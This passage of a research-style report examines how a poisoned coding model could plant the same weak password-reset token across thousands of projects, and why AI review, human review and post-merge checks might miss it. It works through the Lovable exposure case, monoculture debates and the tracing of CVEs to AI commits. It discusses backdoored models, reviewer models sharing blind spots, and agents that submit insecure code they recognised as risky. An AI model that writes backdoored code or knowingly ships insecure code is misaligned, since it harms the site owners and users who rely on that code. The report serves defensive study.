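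The AI reviewers in these 281 cases only left comments and never approved or rejected anything, so this is not evidence that they were strict. The requests that no person reviewed may have been unwanted.

Chowdhury and Ferdous blame noisy comments for the requests that developers closed after AI-only review. In 60% of the 98 closed requests they examined, fewer than a third of the comments pointed to a substantial problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or a design fault. They didn't score the comments on merged requests, so they can't show that noise caused the closures, but the finding does suggest how a correct warning could get lost. They also cite earlier work in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the tool.

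Asking an AI reviewer to be more thorough may produce more false warnings. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts, such as those that ask the model to explain its decision and propose fixes, can lead it to flag correct code as faulty. A correct warning about the token generator could then appear among several false ones.

#### Shared blind spots

A second model is useful as a reviewer only if it catches flaws that the first one missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family share the same architecture, training data and reward signal, and so tend to miss the same flaws.

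The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a flaw has a 40% chance of escaping each of two reviewers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of flaws. If they always miss the same ones, both miss 40% and the second reviewer adds nothing. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the general formula is:

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

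With *p* at 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.12 = 28% of flaws. Of every 100 flaws, 40 get past the first reviewer, and the second catches 12 of those, compared with 24 if the two reviewers were independent.

In the largest measurement of how correlated models' errors are, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using a reviewer model from a different company doesn't make it independent of the model that wrote the code. Most of the tasks did not involve coding, though.

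*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test closer to code review. It used ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. The reviewers were the same model in a fresh session and three models from OpenAI and Google. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. Different models also had fewer finds in common. Of the errors found by at least one of two sessions, both sessions found 52.2% when they used the same model and between 37% and 46% when they used different ones.

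This is the best direct evidence that a different model helps, but it is weak. Two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the original model. On the code modules alone, the same model in a fresh session scored highest. The records of the same-model sessions are incomplete, and Song excluded one run because it was unclear whether the findings were real model output.

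The errors in Song's test were also planted. A model might spot mistakes that somebody else inserted but overlook those it habitually makes itself, so the test could understate shared blind spots. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) avoids planted errors by having one model write a program and another review it. However, its tasks are competitive programming problems and it measures only correctness, so code that generates a predictable token would count as correct.

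Whether review catches the flaw in the reset feature depends a lot on whether the poisoned model can still recognise it when reading the code. The replay test by Deng and colleagues gives some reason to think it could, because agents sometimes recognised a risk and submitted the insecure code anyway. A separate request to look for security problems might therefore lead the model to report the flaw. But training that rewarded predictable tokens might also teach the model to treat them as normal. A fairly cheap poisoning experiment could measure whether a habit of writing a weakness carries over into reviewing for it.

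Teams can also give the reviewer written rules to check against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that a reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself. With a rule such as "all security tokens must come from a cryptographic generator", the reviewer would need far less judgement, at least for weaknesses that somebody has anticipated.

### How much people review

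The most widely quoted number on human review comes from Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular projects in AIDev, 61.4% had no recorded review of any kind. It sounds as if most agent code goes in unread. However, Duma and colleagues also compared agents with people in the projects that had pull requests from both, and there the difference nearly disappears:

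| | Agent requests, all projects | Agent requests, shared projects | Human requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some recorded human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the shared projects, agents' requests were slightly more likely than human ones to get a review, and people took part about equally often in both. So the high overall figure seems to reflect which projects use agents heavily more than leniency towards agents. Siddiq and colleagues note that a single project supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 requests. If none of those had a review, excluding that project would lower the share without a review from 61.4% to about 47%.

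The table counts all submitted pull requests, including those that nobody merged. It includes only written review, so it misses a maintainer who reads every line and merges without commenting. Duma and colleagues warn against assuming that a pull request with no recorded review had no oversight.

A human comment isn't always a review, either. On agents' requests in the shared projects, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human requests. A developer can exchange several such messages with an agent without considering how the agent's code generates tokens.

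#### Merged requests

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) looked at merged requests and found a much less reassuring result. It distinguished between requests that an agent opened from its own bot account and requests that a person opened with an agent's help. Among merged requests from people using agents, 79.0% had no comment or review from any other person, compared with 19.8% of merged requests that people wrote without an agent. Contributors with no earlier code in the project got the least attention when they used an agent and waited only about four hours on average for a merge.

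This gap would remain without the large project in AIDev. Even if all 8,913 of its requests were merged without outside comment, removing them would lower the 79.0% only to about 61%.

The two studies probably differ because Gao and colleagues ignore comments by the person who opened the request, while Duma and colleagues count instructions to agents as human participation. The account used to open the request also matters. When an agent opened a request from a bot account, the developer who asked for the work counted as an outsider, and only about 1% of these requests closed without any human contact. When the developer opened the request personally, their own reading of the code was not counted, so some of the 79.0% may be code that one person checked carefully before submitting it.

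If anyone checked the code before it was merged, it was often only one person. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the same account submitted and merged the request in 77.5% of merged agent requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. The submitter may be the person running the agent. That person has seen the reset link work and wants the feature finished, so they are poorly placed to question the random number generator.

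Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* In 79.1% of them, they found neither a round of feedback and revision nor any changes by a reviewer. Reviewers had clearly shaped the result in 15.4%, mostly by addressing missing tests, build settings or the project's conventions rather than the code's core function. Reviewer involvement varied widely by agent. It occurred in 29 of Copilot's 49 requests but only one of Codex's 167.

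Other studies find more engagement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, but that those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey paper, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. These averages come from very uneven data, so a minority of long discussions can raise them even when most pull requests have none.

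Organisations with established review habits seem to keep them up better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a formal human review on about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically lower for AI-assisted requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. A few heavy AI users may therefore account for most of the unreviewed code. Review did become less common as signs of automation increased.

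#### Whether a reset feature gets a closer look

A password-reset feature handles authentication, so it would probably count as security-related, and such changes get more attention. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests, compared with 77.3% of their other pull requests. The security-related ones took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with under seven minutes for the others, and drew an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0.

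Much of this is due to the size of the requests. When Siddiq and colleagues grouped requests by the length of their descriptions, developers merged short and medium security-related requests as often as others of the same length. A gap remained only among the long ones, where developers merged 53.4% of security-related requests and 60.2% of the others. The typical delay also depended heavily on the agent, ranging from about four minutes for Codex's security-related requests to almost 24 hours for Devin's.

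A competent reviewer who looked at the line that creates the password reset token could spot the weak generator at once, but they might not get to that line. Security-related agent requests changed about 5,300 lines in 30 files on average, and a reset feature may arrive in a request that adds a whole system of user accounts. A reviewer has a fair chance of seeing the flaw in a small request whose title mentions password resets, but is more likely to miss it in a large one, because the line works and looks ordinary.

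The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted more than passing automated checks before they spent time on an AI-written pull request. They asked for a limited scope, a reason for the change and a named person who would maintain the code after the merge. Small requests would make the token easier to find, and a named owner would at least give people someone to send later bug reports to.

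### What happens after merging

At the company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer roughly doubled, while the share of requests that got merged, the share that developers later reverted (undid) and the rate of fixes after merging all stayed flat. If agents routinely got bad code past review, some of the damage should show up afterwards, so these results are good evidence that faster merging did not lead to a wave of visibly broken software.

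A flat revert rate is weaker evidence about hidden flaws, because developers revert a change after noticing something wrong with it, and a predictable token gives no sign of trouble until somebody attacks it or audits the code. Also, if the number of requests doubled while the chance of a hidden flaw in each one stayed the same, the number of hidden flaws doubled too.

Kraishan's results are the strongest evidence in the agents' favour. He found security smells, which are code patterns that suggest a weakness without proving one, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. The odds of a smell were therefore about a third lower for agents (odds ratio 0.63). Most of the difference came from hardcoded credentials and code that runs text as a program, both more common in human pull requests. Claude Code was the exception, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests, but these were also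 about eight times as long.

This seems to conflict with DryRun's test, in which most agent-written pull requests contained a vulnerability. One reason is that Kraishan's method matches patterns in individual lines. It can find a password written into the code but not a missing access check like those in DryRun's applications, because there is no line to match. Another is that agents in established projects often get small, well-defined jobs, while DryRun's agents built applications from scratch. The fair conclusion is that agents don't write more of every kind of insecure code than people do. The average matters less for a trained-in vulnerability, because a model could write more secure code than most programmers and still make the same mistake in every reset feature.

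Kraishan also compared how often merged pull requests were reverted within 90 days. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for humans and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents did not differ significantly from humans. The study identified reverts by looking for commits with revert-style messages on the most heavily changed file, so some of those commits may have undone a different change.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes instead of reverts and got a different result. They searched for pull requests that corrected something an earlier one had introduced, and used a language model, checked against human judgements, to confirm each match. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests had a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of merged human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.10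 to 2.39. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data but the highest rate of confirmed fixes of any agent, perhaps because its mistakes are small enough to correct rather than undo.

About half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, as one would expect for faults that people notice when they use the software. People wouldn't notice the flaw in the reset token that way. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite research by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human-written code. If that holds for reset features, the weak line could stay in place for a long time because nobody has a reason to open the file.

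Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the merged code also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to it, while people opened 27.4%. This is convenient for ordinary bugs, but an agent with a trained-in vulnerability might repeat it in the fix. If a developer reports that reset links expire too early, the agent might rewrite the feature with the right expiry time and the same predictable tokens.

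## How one repeated weakness becomes a shared risk

A predictable reset token in one online shop is a problem for that shop and its customers. If one model wrote the reset features of thousands of shops, the same attack could work on all of them. Correlated vulnerabilities are weaknesses in separate systems that tend to be present or absent together because they share a cause. They existed before coding models did. The Debian and ROCA flaws, for example, each came from a single source and gave many systems weak cryptographic keys.

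Nobody has measured how many projects a poisoned model would affect, so any estimate must use assumed numbers. The closest real example is a popular app-building tool that put the same weakness into many apps without any known poisoning.

### Counting the affected projects

The size of the problem depends on the emission rate *e*, the survival rate *m* and the number of relevant tasks *k*, meaning how often a project asks the model for code in which the weakness could appear. Each task leaves a weakness in the project with probability *e* × *m*. The chance that all *k* tasks leave none is (1 − *e* × *m*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that the project ends up with at least one is:

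q = 1 − (1 − e·m)^k

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100,000 projects and 20% of them, or 20,000, use the model. The model writes a predictable token in 30% of relevant tasks, and 70% of those tokens get through review. Each project has two relevant tasks, perhaps a password-reset link and an invitation link. The chance that a task leaves the flaw in the project is then *e* × *m* = 0.21, and the chance that a project has at least one such flaw is *q* = 1 − 0.79² = 0.376, so about 7,500 projects end up with the flaw.

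The table shows what happens with more tasks per project, and with a review process that lets through half as many weak tokens:

| Relevant tasks per project | Affected projects, 70% survive review | Affected projects, 35% survive review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 13,800 | 8,500 |
| 10 | 18,100 | 13,400 |

Better review halves the number of affected projects when each has one relevant task, but reduces it by only about a quarter when each has ten. When a project uses the model for many such tasks, at least one weak token is more likely to pass review, and an attacker may need only one.

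The formula treats the tasks as independent, which they probably aren't. A team that overlooks a predictable token in the reset feature may well overlook it in the invitation feature too, and an agent may copy the helper function it wrote the first time. If both tasks always turned out the same way, the second would add nothing and the total would stay at 4,200. With two tasks per project, the total is therefore between 4,200 and 7,500.

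### The same average and a different worst case

There are two situations to compare, and in both an average of 200 projects have the flaw. In the first, 20,000 projects each have a 1% chance of containing it, for unrelated reasons. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from the average, is √(20,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 14, so the total will almost always fall between 150 and 250.

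In the other situation, all 20,000 projects use the same model, which has a 2.66% chance of being poisoned. If it is poisoned, about 7,500 projects have the flaw; otherwise, none do. The average is again 0.0266 × 7,500, or about 200, but the standard deviation is 7,500 × √(0.0266 × 0.9734), or about 1,210. The 2.66% was chosen to make the averages equal and is not an estimate of how likely poisoning is.

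| | Independent flaws | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of affected projects | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 1,210 |
| Most likely result | About 200 | 0 |
| Bad result | About 250 | About 7,500 |

This difference would matter a lot to an insurer if every affected project led to a claim of $100,000. With independent flaws, the insurer would expect to pay about $20 million and could be fairly confident of paying less than $25 million. With the shared model, it would probably pay nothing, but it would have a 1-in-38 chance of owing about $750 million.

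Selling more policies makes losses more predictable when flaws are independent, but not when the projects share a model. If the number of projects doubles, the standard deviation for independent flaws falls from 7% of the average to 5%. For the shared model it stays at about six times the average, because the new projects have the flaw exactly when the old ones do.

Past claims would also be a poor guide. If an insurer had covered ten such models in succession, each with a 2.66% chance of poisoning, there would be a 76% chance that it had seen no cases, and its records would then suggest that the risk was zero.

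For incident response teams, the timing of incidents matters as well as the total. Two hundred incidents spread over a year come to about four a week, but a shared flaw may sit unnoticed for months and then cause thousands of incidents within days of somebody publishing the attack. Teams normally handle busy periods by borrowing staff or hiring outside help, but here they would all be looking for help at the same time.

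### What a shared flaw is worth to an attacker

To break into a website, an attacker has to find a flaw and then use it. If many sites share the same flaw, an attacker who has found it at one site doesn't have to search for a new one at the others.

A shared flaw can make small sites worth attacking as a group even when none is worth attacking alone. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary site is worth $500 to an attacker and finding a flaw in it costs $2,000, so attacking it would lose money. Now suppose that studying a popular model costs $50,000 and reveals a flaw in 7,500 of 100,000 sites, each of which then costs $20 to attack. The attacker breaks even after 105 vulnerable sites and makes about $3.55 million from all 7,500. An attacker who can't tell which sites used the model, and so has to try all 100,000, would still make about $1.7 million.

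Kordonsky and colleagues built lookup tables from ordinary models. They say an attacker can build such a table once, from code the attacker generates, and then reuse it against any number of targets. Hanqing Zhao, a graduate researcher who tracks vulnerabilities in AI-written code, similarly says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that someone who finds a pattern in one AI-written codebase can scan for it across thousands of repositories.

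An attacker who has poisoned the model doesn't need to search for the weakness, but the poisoning and each attack still take resources. Exploiting the reset token would also take more than one request per site.

Defenders benefit from the same economics, since one good check can find every copy of the flaw.

### The Lovable case

The Swedish company Lovable makes a tool that builds websites and apps from descriptions in ordinary language. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who works for its competitor Replit, examined a Lovable-built site called Linkable and found that he could read the email addresses of about 500 of its users. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked whether other apps had the same problem (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*).

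In these apps, code in the visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can see. This is safe only if the database itself limits which rows each visitor may read or change, a feature called row-level security. Without those limits, a visitor can edit a query to request every row in a table, and the database will return them all. The app works normally either way, just as the weak reset link does.

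Palmer and Low wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase and altered the database requests those pages sent. It found 303 exposed endpoints (addresses that return data on request) across 170 of the apps, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. They finished the scan a day after Palmer looked at Linkable.

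The 10.3% is not an estimate for all Lovable apps. Palmer presumed the showcase featured polished projects, and the script never logged in or looked beyond the homepage, so the true share could be much higher. But some of the 170 may have been harmless, because a script can't determine whether an owner meant a table to be public.

The flaws also appear to have been clustered. If the 303 endpoints had been scattered at random over the 1,645 apps, about 277 apps would have had at least one, but only 170 did. Some apps may have had no database, and an app with one unprotected table probably tended to have others. This kind of dependence between tasks makes the exposure formula overestimate the number of affected projects.

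#### Lovable's response

By Palmer's account, Lovable at first denied there was a problem. It confirmed receipt of his email on 24 March but didn't otherwise reply. On 14 April another engineer independently found the flaw and posted about it. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that this engineer took 47 minutes to extract home addresses, personal debt amounts and secret keys from several sites on Lovable's recommendation page.

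Ten days later Lovable released a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked only whether an app had any access rules, not whether the rules were correct. Palmer published the vulnerability on 29 May, and Lovable responded on X that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". In April Lovable had told users that sites built with its product were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also recommended a human security review for sensitive data.

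Lovable also disputes the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-48757* (NVD, 2025), which records its position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. This has some merit, since the owners published the apps and could have added the rules. But many of them had chosen Lovable because they couldn't write software, and Palmer's advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), attributes the problem to a lack of secure default rules.

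The US cybersecurity agency CISA also classed the attack as automatable, according to the public database GCVE (2025), so an attacker could run it against one app after another with little manual work.

Nobody has suggested that poisoning was involved. The apps shared a design, a way of connecting to the database, a set of defaults and whatever models wrote their code, and the disclosure doesn't show which of these caused the weakness. It is good evidence that one tool can put the same weakness into many separately owned apps and that strangers can find them with little effort. It is less certain that a habit in a model's weights would spread as evenly, because a platform's defaults apply to every new app, while a model's output can vary each time.

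### The monoculture argument

Security specialists were debating shared flaws long before AI wrote code. In farming, a monoculture is a large area planted with one crop, so a single disease can wipe it all out. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which they said made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

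Geer and colleagues argue that because identical computers have identical flaws, an attack that works on one will work on nearly all of them. Each infected computer can then attack others, which they call cascade failure. Keeping spare computers protects against random breakdowns but not against such an attack, because the spares have the same flaws. They concluded that the only real protection is to use different kinds of systems, so that no single attack reaches them all.

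A poisoned coding model would give many websites the same weakness, but an attack on one mostly wouldn't spread to the others. A post on the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common software suffers more attacks: it is a more attractive target, and an infection spreads faster when most of the computers it reaches are vulnerable. Weak reset tokens would make websites attractive targets, but they wouldn't cause one website to infect another. The damage would grow with the attacker's effort, although automation could keep that effort small.

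#### The case for standardisation

Critics replied that the report ignored the benefits of using the same software. Carroll (2003), in *CCIA Microsoft report*, pointed out that the report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that included several of Microsoft's fiercest competitors. He argued that standard systems are cheaper, easier to find staff for and easier to patch. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith made a similar point about airlines, which standardise their fleets to save money rather than fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect in one of them.

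The savings apply to coding models too. A company that uses one model needs only one set of instructions, one contract and one round of security testing. But the argument about patching is much weaker for model-written code. Microsoft can send an update to every Windows computer, but the company that trained the model can't edit the 7,500 weak reset features, which belong to 7,500 different owners.

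*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the findings of a workshop held after the US Air Force decided to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Organisers Fred Schneider and Ken Birman distinguished configuration attacks, which exploit how a system is set up, from technology attacks, which exploit mistakes in the software itself. They concluded that a monoculture helps against configuration attacks, because experts can prepare one secure setup for everybody, but makes technology attacks worse.

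Lovable's missing database rules fall somewhere between these categories. They were a setup mistake, which a monoculture is supposed to prevent by copying an expert's secure setup, but the tool copied the mistake instead. If the default had been secure, the tool would have spread good rules just as widely. A widely used coding model has a similar advantage if nobody has tampered with it, because once it learns to use secure tokens, it will write them for everyone.

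Exploiting the predictable token is closer to a technology attack. To defend against those, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which a tool makes random changes to each copy of a program without changing what it does. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that relied on a fixed location would fail. Automated diversity wouldn't protect the reset feature, because using the wrong random number generator is part of what the program does, and every altered copy would still produce predictable tokens.

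Geer himself later said in ACM Queue that it was a "head-scratching question" whether identical computers help or harm security.

### Copies that differ and sites nobody can reach

*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) also criticised the argument, although Schneier had co-written the 2003 report. He noted that the Storm worm, which he called particularly virulent, infected between 1 million and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates.

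Model-written code varies even more, because the model writes each copy separately. Predictable tokens in Python and JavaScript come from different random number generators, so an attack on one won't work unchanged on the other. A busy website may also use random numbers for other purposes between two reset requests, which makes the next token harder to calculate. An attacker might need several versions of the attack, and some copies of the flaw may not be worth attacking.

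The details can differ a lot between apps. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a later Lovable education app whose access check was backwards. It blocked logged-in users and gave everyone else full access, exposing 18,697 user records. Someone who tested only whether the app had an access check might have concluded that it was fine.

Access to a system doesn't always lead to anything valuable. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Replit and Base44 objected that a public app is not in itself a security flaw, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public.

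If an attacker can reach and profit from only a tenth of the affected projects, both averages in the earlier comparison fall from 200 to 20. The bad result with a shared model falls from 7,500 to 750. The standard deviation falls from 1,210 to 121 with a shared model and to about 4.5 with independent flaws. The shared model's standard deviation is still 27 times as large.

### Programmers who fail together

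Code written by separate people isn't fully independent, so comparing a shared model with independent flaws is unfair to models in one respect. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. The technique relies on the versions having different bugs.

Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all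 27 on a million more.

The 27 versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But when versions failed, they often failed together, with as many as eight failing on the same input. Independent programs with failure rates this low would almost never do that. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that they could reject the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, at least for this particular program.

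Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes, partly because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized their experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, including products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from different agents shared failures,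 as did programs in different languages.

Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of bug, which Ron and colleagues traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The reset feature's specification has a similar weakness, because people who ask for a password-reset link rarely say that the token must be unpredictable. The programmer or model has to supply that requirement. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the task, and changing the model or the programmer won't remove it.

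Human-written code probably lies between the two situations in the comparison. Programmers copy from the same tutorials and forget the same unstated requirements, but their mistakes have many separate causes. Poisoning the model could add a single cause that affects every project using it.

In the experiment with agents, Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. Different versions can therefore be useful even if they aren't independent. But voting wouldn't work for reset tokens, because three secure versions would produce three different random strings and there would be no majority. A predictable string would also look no different from the others.

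### Spreading projects across several models

Using different models can still limit how many projects one poisoned model affects. Suppose the same 20,000 projects are divided equally among several models, each with its own independent 2.66% chance of being poisoned, and all the other assumptions stay the same:

| Number of models | Projects hit by one poisoned model | Chance that at least one model is poisoned | Average number hit | Standard deviation |
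|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 2.7% | 200 | 1,210 |
| 4 | 1,880 | 10.2% | 200 | 605 |
| 10 | 750 | 23.6% | 200 | 383 |

The average number of affected projects doesn't change. With four models instead of one, an incident is almost four times as likely but affects a quarter as many projects. If the causes are independent, the chance that all four models are poisoned at once is about one in two million.

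The real market has several large vendors, so no single model would write all the code. Companies also replace their models often. If the projects used four successive versions of a model and only one was poisoned, the result would be the same as in the second row. But replacing a model doesn't remove the code it has already written, so the flaws from the poisoned version would remain after most developers had stopped using it.

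The table is too optimistic if the models aren't independent. Vendors may train on the same public code, buy data from the same supplier or use one model's output to train another. Someone who poisoned a shared source could affect several models at once. Successive versions from one vendor probably share even more training data. Schneier argued that two operating systems are little better than one, and two models trained on mostly the same data might not be much better than one either.

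Using several models can also make an individual company less safe. Schneier pointed out that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part. Suppose a company builds its internal tools with four models, and an attacker who gets into one tool can reach the rest. The company has a 10.2% chance of using a poisoned model, compared with 2.7% if it used only one, and it has four models to test. An insurer would prefer its customers to use different models from one another, but each customer might be safer choosing one model and checking it thoroughly.

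## Tracing scattered vulnerabilities to one model

Suppose that over a few months, people report predictable password-reset tokens in an online shop, a booking system and a school's message board. Each report names the product and perhaps a class of weakness, such as CWE-338, but not the model that wrote the code. The three maintainers fix their own products and have no particular reason to discuss the flaw with each other.

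Searching for other CVEs in the same class wouldn't help much. CWE-338 covers weak random numbers in everything from session cookies to encryption keys, and most of these flaws are unrelated. Some records may not list a class. Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, no longer promptly adds details to many CVEs, because submissions rose by about 263% between 2020 and 2025.

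Similarities in the code are better clues. If all three products have a helper function with the same name, structure and weak generator, a common author is a reasonable guess. To check, someone has to trace each flaw to the change that introduced it and find out who or what wrote that change. Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) have done this for public vulnerabilities since May 2025 to count ordinary AI-written flaws. They aren't looking for poisoning, but an investigation of a poisoned model would have to begin the same way.

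### From a report to the change behind it

The lab's Vibe Security Radar traces vulnerabilities to commits. A commit is a saved set of changes in a project's history, with an author, a date and a short message.

For the reset token, the lab's software would collect the advisory from a public database and follow its links to the commit that fixed the flaw. If it found no link, it would search GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number. The fix replaces a call to Python's `random` module with a call to `secrets`.

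The next step uses `git blame`, which shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Running it on the line as it stood before the fix identifies the commit that put the weak generator there. The software then checks that commit for traces of an AI tool, such as a line crediting the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. The project's website lists 40 tools whose traces the software can recognise.

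Finally, a language model checks the result. It reads the fix and describes the flaw, then reads each commit with an AI signature and judges whether that commit introduced the flaw. This is needed because `git blame` finds the last change to a line, which may not be the original mistake. It would attribute someone else's error to an agent that only changed the line's indentation. The researchers warn that the checking model can misjudge borderline cases.

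The method works well for the reset token because the fix changes one faulty line. A missing rate limit would be harder to trace because the fix mostly adds new lines, so there may be no faulty line to run the command on.

### The 2026 counts

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Georgia Tech researchers found six AI-linked vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech adds about 18 from 2025, for a total of 74. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that the researchers examined 43,849 advisories. A later version of the project's website, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, with coverage ending on 24 March 2026.

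According to the website, only 24% of those advisories had a fix, so the researchers could trace at most about 11,200 of them, and 78 is about 0.7% of that number.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that the low count "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality". He pointed out that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so AI tools would have to be implausibly safe to cause so few vulnerabilities. The age of the code probably explains part of the gap too. An advisory published in 2026 may concern code written years before coding agents existed, so today's share of commits is the wrong comparison.

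OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that connects to chat services, has more than 300 security advisories and, according to Zhao, relies heavily on AI-written code. But its developers removed most traces of AI use, and the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 cases.

Zhao's team extrapolates from projects like OpenClaw to estimate that the true number across open-source software is five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. If AI wrote the code behind every OpenClaw advisory, OpenClaw's multiplier would be about 15. For a project that never removes signatures, the multiplier would be close to one. Nobody knows which kind of project is more typical.

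OpenClaw also accounts for about a quarter of the 74 confirmed cases. Twenty flaws in one project are much weaker evidence of a model's tendencies than one flaw in each of 20 projects, because they may all stem from the same developers, design and instructions. Someone looking for a common source should count affected projects as well as reports.

### Missing signatures

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases from March, GitHub Copilot for four, Devin for two, and Aether and Cursor for one each. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code leads mostly because it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The counts therefore don't show that Claude Code is the least secure of the five.

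Even Claude Code's signature is optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can replace it with any text they like, and that Cursor's users can switch off its signature. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its code editor in three consecutive releases, so a jump in commits crediting Copilot could come from a settings change.

A search can also miss most of a coding agent's commits if it looks for the wrong kind of signature. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories in several ways and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to autumn 2025. Searching only for its bot account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

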